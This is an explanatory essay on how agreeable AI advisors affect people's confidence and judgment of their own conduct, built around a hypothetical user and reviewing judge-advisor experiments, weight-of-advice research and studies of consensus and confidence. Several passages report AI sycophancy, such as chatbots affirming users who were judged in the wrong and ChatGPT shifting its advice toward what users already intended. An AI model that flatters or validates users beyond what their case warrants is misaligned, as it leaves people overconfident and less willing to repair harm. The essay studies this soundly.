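# How agreeable AI advisors change people's confidence and their judgment of their own conduct

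## What agreeable advice is and how advice is studied

Agreeable advice takes the side of the person who asks for it. Friends give it, and so do chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (programs that learn to write replies by training on large amounts of text). People now ask these systems about their own conduct, such as whether they were unfair to a colleague or owe someone an apology, and the systems often tell them they did nothing wrong. Researchers have only recently started to test how such replies affect the people who read them. They can draw on about thirty years of experiments on how people use advice, though most of these used questions with a checkable answer, such as the distance between two cities.

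In a hypothetical case, Ana skips her brother's birthday dinner to work and tells him she is ill. That evening, she thinks she probably owes him an apology. She describes what happened to an AI system and asks whether she was wrong. The AI replies that her job matters, that the excuse spared his feelings, and that having priorities doesn't make her a bad sister. The reply might change her mind about the apology. It might also leave that judgment unchanged but affect something else, such as how sure she is of it or what she thinks of herself.

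Requests for personal advice are a small share of AI use, but many people make them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI system, someone asked what they should do in their own life. About 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, or some 4,500 conversations (0.7% of the sample). The count may miss some people in Ana's position, since it covers questions like "Should I…?" and she is asking about something she has already done. Surveys give much larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations, so someone who asked a single time a year ago counts fully. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice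 from AI.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the case warrants. The main difficulty is judging what the case warrants. If a user did nothing wrong, an AI that tells them so is agreeable but not sycophantic, so calling a reply sycophantic requires a standard to compare it with.

Factual claims are easy to check. If a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the AI agrees, anyone can find the error in an atlas. Most early measurements of sycophancy worked this way. Cheng and colleagues argue that these measurements miss the more consequential kind, which they call social sycophancy, where the AI affirms the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. An AI can do this even while contradicting the user. In their example, a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers "You did what's right for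 you". A researcher counting agreement with explicit claims would score that answer as disagreement.

The question about Ana's dinner has no answer that can be looked up, so researchers have used different substitutes. Cheng and colleagues used the judgment of other people. Some of their cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts whose writers had been voted to be in the wrong and checked how often AI models affirmed what the writers had done. The models also affirmed users more readily than people did on ordinary advice questions. Anthropic instead assessed the manner of the reply, using an automatic grader to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

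These standards can conflict. An AI that weighed Ana's case carefully and concluded that the lie was forgivable might satisfy Anthropic's grader but disagree with a crowd that thought she behaved badly. The crowd's judgment is also imperfect, because Reddit voters, like the AI, have mostly read only one party's account. Anthropic treats this one-sidedness as a separate problem and gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The partner may well be doing so, but the AI can't verify it, so "definitely" is unjustified. Ana's AI likewise has no information about whether this was the first family dinner she had missed or the fifth.

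In experiments, researchers usually instruct an AI to behave in a certain way, then compare people who talked to different versions of it. They instruct an agreeable AI to side with the user, a neutral AI to take no side, and a challenging AI to question the user. A default AI is the product as shipped. If people are more sure of themselves after talking to an agreeable AI than after talking to a challenging one, the agreeable AI may have raised their certainty, or the challenging one may have lowered it. To tell which happened, a study also needs a group that talked to a neutral AI or to none.

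### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about advice comes from one procedure, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that research on group decisions mostly studied equal partners, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered a patient consulting a doctor, where two people take part but only one decides. Sniezek and Buckley therefore gave their participants unequal roles. The judge receives advice and is solely responsible for the final decision, while the advisor gives an opinion but has no vote.

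The experimenters wanted to isolate the effect of advice from the rest of the interaction between two people, so they minimized contact. Advisors wrote down their advice and the experimenters passed it on, with no conversation. Treffenstädt notes that in many later experiments, the "advisor" was a series of numbers from a computer or an earlier study.

A recent example shows the steps. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked students to estimate air distances between European capitals. With invented answers, one round goes like this:

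1. The judge gives a first answer alone. For London to Rome, she types 1,000 km.
2. She rates her confidence in that answer from 1 (not at all confident) to 7 (very confident), and picks 3.
3. She sees the advice, which is an earlier participant's estimate: 1,400 km.
4. She gives a final answer. She may keep her own, adopt the advice or land in between, and she settles on 1,100 km.
5. She rates her confidence again, and this time picks 5.

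She has moved 100 km out of a possible 400. Researchers call that share, here a quarter, the weight of advice. Schultze and colleagues also ran a group that received no advice but still answered every question twice. People can change their answers just by thinking again, and without this group the experimenters might have attributed those changes to the advice. Similarly, typing out the story of the dinner could shift Ana's view of it before the AI replies.

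Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, divides the tasks in judge-advisor experiments into estimation tasks, in which the judge gives a number, and choice tasks, in which the judge picks one of several options. Ana's question is closer to a choice, though it has no known correct answer. Chang also lists five kinds of advice: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information, help with how to decide, and social support, which means acknowledging that the decision is hard and that the advisor is on the person's side. Another student's estimate of a distance offers no social support. The AI's reply to Ana combines a verdict on the lie with a fair amount of comfort, so if she then decides not to apologize, it's hard to tell which of the two influenced her decision.

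Experiments like these do not closely resemble what Ana is doing, judging by a 2023 review by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* covers 143 articles, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, participants answer quantitative questions, see an anonymous stranger's opinion whether they want it or not, and revise their answers within minutes, often with a small payment at stake. Ana, by contrast, went looking for advice. She knows the person she may have hurt, will see him again, and would probably like the answer to her question to be no.

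I think a further difference matters more than any of these, and it concerns where the advice comes from.

Schultze and colleagues explain that taking advice improves accuracy when the advisor's opinion is well meant and independent of the judge's. Separate people make partly different errors, which cancel out when the judge combines the answers. For example, the distance between London and Rome is about 1,430 km. If the judge guesses 1,000 km and the advisor guesses 1,800, the midpoint of 1,400 is very close. If the advisor had copied the judge's 1,000, combining the two guesses would have gained nothing. When an AI bases its verdict on the way Ana tells the story, its opinion is at least partly a copy of hers.

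Experimenters have built agreeable advisors on purpose. *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, describes a task in which participants guessed the year of a twentieth-century event and then saw advice from a computer-generated advisor. Some advisors suggested a year near the correct one, while others suggested a year near the participant's own answer. The second kind of advice contains no new information about when the event happened, so it is a fairly clean laboratory model of sycophancy about facts.

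### Accuracy, calibration and effect size

Accuracy is how close an answer comes to the truth. Schultze and colleagues measured it using the error as a percentage of the true distance. In the example, the true distance was 1,430 km, and the judge was off by 430 km (30%) before the advice and 330 km (23%) after it. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

Confidence is how sure a person is of being right, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose someone answers ten questions and is 80% sure of each answer. She is well calibrated if eight are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only six are. If she has six right and an advisor's agreement with all ten answers raises her confidence to 90%, her overconfidence grows to 30 points but her accuracy stays the same. A researcher who recorded only her answers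 would conclude that the advice had no effect.

Measuring calibration in this strict sense requires people to give their confidence as a probability. A rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular share of correct answers, so such ratings can show that confidence rose but not, by themselves, that it is too high. An alternative is to hold accuracy constant and measure confidence. In another task from *General method*, participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds and judged which held more. The software made the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. This rule settles at the difficulty where participants have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, then *p*² = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.71, which matches the chapter's target of around 71%. Because accuracy on first answers is held at that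 level, differences in people's confidence in those answers can't be explained by some people being better at the task.

Neither measure is easy to apply to Ana. There is no agreed answer to whether she was wrong. Even with a substitute such as a crowd's verdict, calibration is measured across many judgments, so her one answer can't show that she is badly calibrated.

The standardized effect size *d* expresses the difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary:

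*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the distance experiment, the advisors' average error was 43.18% and the judges' was 63.73%, a gap of 20.55 points. The standard deviations were 16.46 and 59.30, which combine to about 43.5 (the square root of the average of their squares). Dividing 20.55 by 43.5 gives the *d* of 0.47 that Schultze and colleagues report. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

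Because *d* has no units, it allows rough comparisons between a study that measured kilometers and one that used a seven-point rating. But it can mislead readers about the typical person. The advisors here did better than the judges in only 56% of cases. Most of their advantage came from having no terrible guessers. The worst advisor's average error was 146%, while the worst judge's was 458%.

### Four things that advice can change

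The judge-advisor procedure records an answer and, usually, a confidence rating. Advice about one's own conduct can also change how responsible a person feels for acting on it, and what they think of their own character. For Ana, the four might look like this:

| What changes | Before the reply | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I was wrong to lie to him." | "The lie was all right." |
| Confidence | "Skipping dinner was fine, I suppose." | "Skipping dinner was definitely fine." |
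| Felt responsibility | "If I don't apologize, that's on me." | "Even the AI saw no need to apologize." |
| View of own character | "I can be a selfish sister." | "I'm a considerate person." |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Ana might still believe she should apologize but decide not to, and feel less responsible for that decision because the AI had a part in it. Psychologists call this last effect responsibility diffusion.

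Moral self-assessment is a person's judgment of their own conduct in a particular case (was I right?) and of their own character (how moral am I?). The two judgments often go together, but an AI can move them in opposite directions. If it tells Ana that the lie was wrong but adds that only a caring sister would lose sleep over it, she may think worse of the lie and better of her character. A study that measured only her judgment of the lie would find that the reply made her more self-critical, and would miss her improved view of her character.

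Cheng and colleagues studied how people judge their own conduct. Participants rated how far they had been "in the right" in a conflict (perceived rightness) and how willing they were to apologize, take the initiative in improving the situation or change their own behavior (repair intention). A rating of rightness combines a person's judgment with their confidence in it. If Ana's rating goes from 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale, she may have come to think that less of the blame is hers, or she may hold the same view more firmly. A separate question about how sure she is would help to distinguish these. Repair intention is separate from both, since Ana could decide that she was entirely in the right and still ring her brother to apologize because she wants to be invited next year.

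## How much weight people give to advice

The general formula for the weight of advice, which was a quarter in the distance example, is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, sees an advisor's guess of 300 and settles on 237. The weight she gives the advice is (237 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.37. If she had kept 200 it would be 0, and if she had switched to 300 it would be 1. The weight can also fall outside that range. A final answer of 190 gives −0.1, because she moved away from the advice, and 320 gives 1.2. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, reported that such answers made up less than 5% of cases. Like many researchers, they counted negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1, so a judge who moves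 away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way when it suggested a poor advisor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. Their age, gender and culture had no detectable effect. The pattern of results also suggested that some studies that found less movement were never published, so the true averages may be a little lower.

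### Egocentric discounting

A weight of 0.39 is too low only if the advice deserved more, and what it deserves depends on how accurate the two people are. Suppose the judge and the advisor make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their errors have variances *J* and *A*. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a larger variance means larger errors.) If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the error variance of her final answer is (1 − *w*)²*J* + *w*²*A*. This is smallest when:

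*w* = *J* / (*J* + *A*)

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75.

Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight than it deserves. *Context of advice*, another chapter of the Oxford thesis that describes the date task, reviews the evidence for it. In most experiments the advisors are at least as accurate as the judges, so their advice deserves at least half the weight, but it usually gets less. The chapter warns against treating every low weight as discounting, since many experimenters don't report enough to work out the best weight. People can also give advice too much weight. In one experiment, participants saw numbers labeled as the output of a random number generator. The numbers deserved no weight, but participants gave them about as much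 as they gave advice from people who hadn't been described as experts.

People seem able to combine opinions well when none of them is their own. Yaniv (2012) compared "blindfolded" participants, who had no prior opinion, with participants who had one. The blindfolded participants weighed other people's opinions without bias and made more accurate estimates, but were less confident in those estimates. The others stuck to what they already thought. An explanation of why people discount advice therefore has to account for what is special about their own opinions.

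Overconfidence may be only part of the reason people give advice too little weight. Judges may weigh opinions by accuracy, as they should, but overrate their own accuracy. This fits the findings that people take more advice on harder tasks, such as guessing someone's weight from a blurred photograph instead of a clear one, and less after experimenters make them feel powerful. However, when Soll and Mannes collected judges' assessments of their own and their advisors' accuracy, the judges gave advice less weight than even those assessments justified.

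Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed instead that judges know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's. Hütter and Ache built on this idea, reasoning that people could reduce the imbalance by collecting more advice. According to *Context of advice*, participants who could ask for as many calorie estimates as they liked asked for many, but the estimates had little influence. The strongest evidence against Yaniv and Kleinberger's idea comes from Trouche and colleagues, who secretly presented judges' own earlier estimates as advice and the advice as their own estimates. Judges favored whichever number they believed was theirs, even though swapping the labels gave them no new reasons for it.

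Harvey and Harries had earlier used a similar swap to test anchoring, the tendency for later estimates to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Anchoring predicts that judges will stay near their real first estimate whatever its label, but they stayed near the number labeled "own estimate".

In *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”*, Liberman, Minson and colleagues tested the idea that people think they see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased. They put 82 people into pairs and asked them ten political questions, such as whether to remove "under God" from the Pledge of Allegiance. Each person estimated what share of their peers had answered yes, saw their partner's estimate and then revised their own. On average, they moved 28.6% of the way toward their partner's estimate. They rated their own estimates as more objective than their partner's,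 and the larger this difference, the less weight they gave their partner's estimate. People gave their partner's estimate more weight when they made these ratings before revising instead of after.

That is decent evidence that perceived objectivity plays a part. *Context of advice* objects that someone who really believed she saw the plain truth would have no reason to change her opinion in response to advice, yet people do change theirs.

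Trouche and colleagues suggest that discounting is a form of wariness, which evolved because advisors sometimes have interests of their own. *Context of advice* extends this to honest advisors, who may put less thought into someone else's problem or fail to make themselves understood. On this view, discounting is a sensible habit that people keep in the laboratory, even though the advisor there has no reason to mislead them. In support of this, judges give less weight to advisors with a conflict of interest, at least when the judges aren't anxious. But almost any account on which people care about the quality of advice would predict that too, and wariness explains why the habit might exist, not the mental process behind it. None of these explanations covers all the evidence. The label swaps probably narrow them down the most, since they show that believing an answer is one's own is enough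 to favor it.

### When averaging beats choosing

A judge who wants to be accurate can average the two answers, choose the one she thinks is better, or weight them by accuracy. Under the same assumptions as before, the error variances are as follows (lower is better):

| Strategy | Error variance | Equally accurate (*J* = 1, *A* = 1) | Advisor better (*J* = 3, *A* = 1) | Advisor much better (*J* = 6, *A* = 1) |
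|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | *J* | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | (*J* + *A*) / 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Choose the more accurate person | smaller of *J* and *A* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight by accuracy | *JA* / (*J* + *A*) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Averaging beats choosing the better person unless one person's error variance is more than three times the other's, that is, unless the worse person's typical error is at least about 1.7 times as large. This comparison favors choosing, because it assumes that the judge knows who is better. If she picks the wrong person in the last column, her error variance is 6.

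Weighting the two estimates by accuracy works best if the judge knows both error variances, but it still works fairly well if she misjudges them by a fair amount. Suppose that she and the advisor each have an error variance of 1, but she thinks hers is only a third of the advisor's. She will give the advice a weight of 0.25, and her combined estimate will have an error variance of 0.625. That is worse than the 0.5 she would get by averaging, but much better than the 1 she would get by trusting only herself. Simple averaging is safer when the gap in ability is small or hard to judge.

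By the same arithmetic, a judge who gives equally accurate advice a weight of 0.39 loses very little, with an error variance of 0.52 instead of the 0.50 she would get from equal weighting. Real judges seem to lose more. In a second study by Liberman and colleagues, 130 Israeli students estimated how many of their peers shared their political views. Their average error was 18.4 percentage points when they answered alone and 16.8 after they saw a partner's estimate. Averaging the two estimates every time would have reduced the error by 2.5 points instead of 1.6. When the pairs had to discuss each question and agree on a joint estimate, the error fell to 15.6, and it was 15.9 when they went back to answering alone.

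### What an average weight hides

One reason for the larger loss may be that few judges behave like the average judge. For example, ten people might all start at 200 coins and see advice of 300. Five keep 200, two switch to 300, and the other three end on 250, 260 and 260. Their average weight on the advice is 0.37, the same as if all ten had settled on 237, but none of them gave it that weight.

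The average weight doesn't show whether advice made judges more accurate. If 61% of judges ignored the advice and 39% adopted it, the average would be 0.39, but judges paired with equally accurate advisors would gain no accuracy, because each would give one person's answer rather than combine the two. The average also doesn't show how a change in weight came about. Suppose experimenters describe the advisor as an expert, and the average in a group of ten rises from 0.37 to 0.47. One person who would have ignored the advice may have adopted it, or three people who would have compromised anyway may each have moved further toward it.

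"Dual hurdle" models deal with this by splitting the decision into two steps. The judge first declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or compromises. If she compromises, she then decides how far to move. The average weight becomes:

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

For the ten coin guessers this is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.57, which again gives 0.37, but each part can now vary separately. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied such a model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people seldom adopted advice completely. Responses varied a lot between studies and between people, though, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

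The two-step model still counts everyone who keeps their first answer as having declined the advice. Some of these people thought the advisor was wrong, but others may have kept their answer because the advisor had more or less confirmed it.

### When the advisor agrees

Suppose the judge guesses 200 coins, the advisor also says 200, and the judge keeps her answer. The weight of advice is then (200 − 200) / (200 − 200), or 0/0, which is undefined. The two-step model doesn't help, because keeping 200 fits both declining the advice and adopting it. When an advisor always agrees, the standard measure can't show whether the judge ignored the agreement or was pleased by it.

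The formula also works poorly when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. If her first estimate is 200 coins, the advice is 204, and she rounds her final answer to 210, the weight is 2.5. The same ten-coin shift toward advice of 300 gives a weight of 0.1.

Researchers usually exclude trials in which the advice matches the participant's first estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game and excluded every round in which the advice matched the first forecast. For their main averages, they also excluded rounds in which the two were less than five units apart. This removed only 3 of 414 rounds, because they had fixed the advice beforehand and it was rarely close to participants' first forecasts. With an agreeable advisor, the same rule could exclude most of the data.

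Liu and Sinchaisri also used regression to find the single weight that best predicted everyone's revisions. Regression avoids division by zero, but it doesn't recover the lost information. Each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice. A round with a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 10, and a round with no gap doesn't count at all.

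Another option is to design the advice so that it never matches the judge's first answer. In the 2015 experiments by Schultze and colleagues, a program calculated the advice by raising or lowering that answer by 5% to 75%. The smallest gap, 5% before rounding, was small enough to show what happens as advice gets closer to the judge's answer. The 27 students in the first experiment estimated 60 distances between capitals and believed that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier study.

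Judges gave little weight to the advice closest to their first answer. The weight rose steeply as the distance grew, then declined slowly. When the advice was 5% away, judges kept their first answer in about 80% of cases, although they became more confident in it. They ignored advice much less often once it was at least 20% away. The pattern was the same when 31 other students estimated the calories in food. Schultze and colleagues think judges treat very close answers as practically the same, so someone who has guessed 1,000 km and sees 1,050 has little reason to change the guess.

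Other researchers have found different patterns. Yaniv reported in 2004 that people gave the nearest advice the most weight, while *Context of advice* reports that Hütter and Ache found the opposite, with more distant advice having more influence. The conflict may partly come from how researchers measured distance. Yaniv sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, so the "near" group could have hidden a drop in weight for the very nearest advice. To check whether the sorting itself had changed how judges behaved, Schultze and colleagues gave some of 104 students advice at a few fixed distances and others advice at many. They found no effect on the weights.

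The disagreement is about how far judges move toward the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, the number of kilometers or calories by which judges changed their estimates grew steadily with that gap, so near advice produced the smallest changes on either measure.

*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure, the "influence of advice", that can register the effect of advice that agrees with the judge. Judges give probabilities for all the possible answers instead of a single best guess, and the measure reflects how far the whole set of probabilities changes. After hearing advice, a judge could keep 200 as her best guess but put the chance that the answer is between 180 and 220 at 70% instead of 40%. The weight of advice would not register this change because it only tracks changes in the best guess.

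### AI advice and human advice

Agreement from an AI system might affect people differently than agreement from a person if they gave the AI's advice much more or much less weight. Research on older kinds of algorithm has mixed findings. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion, in which people resist relying on an algorithm even though it outperforms human judgment, and algorithm appreciation, in which they follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. Which one appears depends on the context, and aversion is often stronger among experts. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) lists seeing the algorithm make a mistake as one trigger for aversion. Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people forecasting share prices gave less weight to advice labeled as coming from a statistical model than to the same advice from a human expert.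 More recently, another talk at the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their work reported appreciation and no aversion.

In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, 69 people predicted things like the number of applications to a city grant program. The advice they received was labeled as coming from a city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. On average, participants gave these sources weights of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively, differences small enough to be chance. The regression method gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which puts the city's AI first instead of last. Regression counts large gaps between the advice and a participant's own forecast more heavily, so the higher numbers suggest that participants gave more weight to advice that was far from their forecasts, or that the large gaps came up on questions they knew less about.

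These results suggest that people give advice labeled "AI" roughly the weight that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general. Neither set of results supports a strong claim about AI, because the advice consisted of prepared numbers under different labels and no participant talked to an AI. Each label also went with its own forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so a difference between labels could have come from the tasks.

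In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a real AI, ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy than the human advisors (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing. Yet they gave £25.8 on average after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. The data were weak evidence for no effect and did not rule out a small one.

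Maier and colleagues also found a likely reason why such a trusted advisor had so little effect. When they asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.7 on average, close to the human advisors' £35.9. They conclude that the AI accommodated the people it was talking to. Someone who plans to give £30 and gives advice a weight of 0.39 would raise her donation to about £56 if the AI suggested £97, but only to about £33 if it suggested £37, even though she trusts it equally in both cases.

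### The prediction for an agreeable AI

The change in a person's answer equals the weight they give the advice times the gap between the advice and their first answer. If an AI repeats the user's own view, the gap is zero, so the predicted change is zero however much the user trusts the AI. Advice that differs slightly from the user's view changes the answer very little. When advice was 5% away from their first answer, judges kept that answer about 80% of the time. Even if they had fully adopted the advice the rest of the time, the average shift would have been only 1% of the first answer.

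Egocentric discounting, in which people move only part of the way toward an advisor's opinion, limits the harm from advice that is wrong and differs from their own view. It doesn't protect them when an agreeable AI repeats their own opinion, because there is no difference to discount.

Ana's case is less clear. She at first thought she probably owed her brother an apology, and the AI told her she didn't. If people weigh advice about right and wrong roughly as they weigh advice about distances, she might move toward the AI's view. Someone who was already convinced that the lie was fine could get the same reply, but their view wouldn't shift because the AI's matched it.

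An agreeable advisor can leave a person's answer unchanged when independent advice would have improved it. Suppose the jar holds 300 coins and a judge first guesses 200. If she gives a weight of 0.39 to an independent advisor's guess of 300, she ends on 239, and her error shrinks from 100 coins to 61. With an agreeable advisor, she stays at 200. Researchers who looked only at the agreeable group would see no change, and they would need a group with independent advice to notice the missed improvement. To find the effect of the agreement itself, they would have to measure something other than her answer, such as how sure of it she has become.

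## Why agreement makes people more certain

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people often become surer of an answer when they discuss it with someone who agrees. The two main explanations are that discussing a decision leads people to assemble reasons for what they already think, and that they see agreement as evidence that they are right.

### Talking and agreeing

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, tested the common belief that people talk decisions over to collect information. Over 90% of the students they surveyed said they consulted others about important decisions, and the students named information as the main benefit. In the experiments, people talked with others before making a final decision alone. When they predicted sports results, talking made them more confident but not more accurate or better calibrated.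 When they discussed dilemmas about taking risks, people often kept their choice and were no less sure of it, even when all their partners disagreed.

Someone collecting information should have responded to that. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that conversation mostly makes people explain their choice, and that explaining it makes them more confident. They call this rationale construction. In a further study, which they describe as a preliminary test, people also became more confident when they built a case for their position without talking to anyone. If this were the whole explanation, Ana could become surer of herself whatever the AI replied.

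An AI can also make people more certain by giving them reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical styles of AI advice and found that confidence rose after every one, including styles that didn't improve accuracy. Neither AI was set up to agree with people, so an AI can make people too sure even when it isn't designed to be agreeable.

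*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) helps separate the effect of agreement from the effect of discussion. Forty pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Each student chose alone and rated the chance of being right from 50% to 100%. The partners then discussed the lines, settled on a joint answer and separately rated their confidence in it. When both had picked the same line, which happened in two thirds of trials, they talked for an average of 6 seconds and their confidence rose from 75% to 83%. When they had picked different lines, they talked for 73 seconds and their confidence rose only from 72% to 76%. Six seconds leaves little time to exchange arguments, so most of the rise among agreeing pairs probably came from the agreement.

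Koriat's second experiment, on geography questions, gave a less clear result. Confidence rose by 3 points when partners had agreed and by 4 when they had disagreed, though the agreeing pairs started at 86% and had less room to rise. Talking itself therefore probably raises confidence too. Neither experiment had a group that answered twice alone, so considering the question a second time may explain part of every rise.

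Confidence also rose when partners agreed on a wrong answer. Koriat had chosen half of the line drawings because most people misjudge them. Students working alone got only 33% of these right, but on average they estimated a 72% chance of being right. Discussion made answers slightly less accurate, and when a pair settled on a wrong answer to one of these questions, their confidence in it rose from 72% to 80%.

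### Consensus and correctness

The popular answer to most questions is also the correct one, so it is hard to tell whether confidence follows popularity or correctness. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, separated the two by including many questions that most people get wrong. For example, the more confident of two people is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. People's confidence followed the popular answer on both kinds of question, even though nobody knew what the others had answered.

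Koriat proposes that people recall a few clues and feel confident when those clues support the same answer. People with similar experience share the same clues. Most of them have heard more about Sydney than about Canberra, for example, so they tend to name Sydney as Australia's capital and feel sure of it. To test how this affects joint decisions, Koriat paired people's answers without having them talk, and always took the more confident person's answer. On line and shape questions that most people got right, this gave 86% correct answers, compared with 82% for the better member of each pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it gave 20%, below the worse member's 25%.

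Two people who share a misleading clue will agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The same may be true when an AI agrees with a person, because the AI learned from what people have written. It could agree with a common misconception without being sycophantic.

People could protect themselves by asking where the agreement came from, but they often give this too little weight. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt. After each estimate, participants saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. On half the trials, the experimenters drew the three at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they picked the three closest to the participant's first estimate and said so on screen.

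Participants became more confident after seeing the handpicked opinions but not after seeing the random ones. They also chose to bet on their final estimates in 58% of trials with handpicked opinions, compared with 42% of trials with random ones. Yet their final estimates were more accurate with random opinions.

A commenter on *Echo Chamber Confidence*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the experiment, asked whether the result came from the opinions themselves or from the line on the screen saying how they had been chosen. The two always changed together, so the design can't fully separate them. The closeness of the opinions is the likelier cause, because a notice that they had been picked for closeness should, if anything, have made people more cautious. In a conference abstract, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) add that people were aware on each trial of how the opinions had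 been chosen. Participants seem to have known that the agreement was manufactured and been reassured by it anyway.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar effect with news. In their study, 240 American adults read invented articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, but the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Compared with the third group, agreement was 15 points higher among people whose optimistic articles cited four experts and 13 points higher among those whose optimistic articles all cited one. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

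Readers might reasonably assume that four journalists would not all rely on a poor expert, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who couldn't have checked anything. The increases were 12 and 11 points. People made the same mistake even right after saying that several independent sources are more believable than one. They did discount repetition when the information was something a witness could see directly.

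People seem able to make some allowance for a source that is obviously biased. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) found that people inferred accuracy and competence from agreement, but less strongly when the people who agreed were systematically biased. However, an agreeable AI may not seem biased to someone who thinks it's right.

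People can also create agreement without noticing. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), students estimated the dates of historical events either before or after seeing another student's estimates. Those who saw the other student's estimates first gave answers closer to them, even when they were supposed to answer independently. They were also more confident in the other student's estimates than those who had answered first, apparently because those estimates were so close to what they took to be their own. Someone who asks an AI before making up her mind could later count her own opinion as support for the AI's.

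### When agreement is evidence

None of this means that people should ignore agreement. How much it is worth depends on how much more likely the advisor is to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(agree if right) / P(agree if wrong)

Suppose a well-calibrated user picks one of two answers and is 70% sure of it. Her odds of being right are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. An independent advisor who is right 70% of the time will agree with her 70% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds by 2.33, raising them to 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. On 100 such questions, both will be right on about 49 and both wrong on about 9, so they are right in about 49 of the 58 cases where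 they agree, which is again about 84%.

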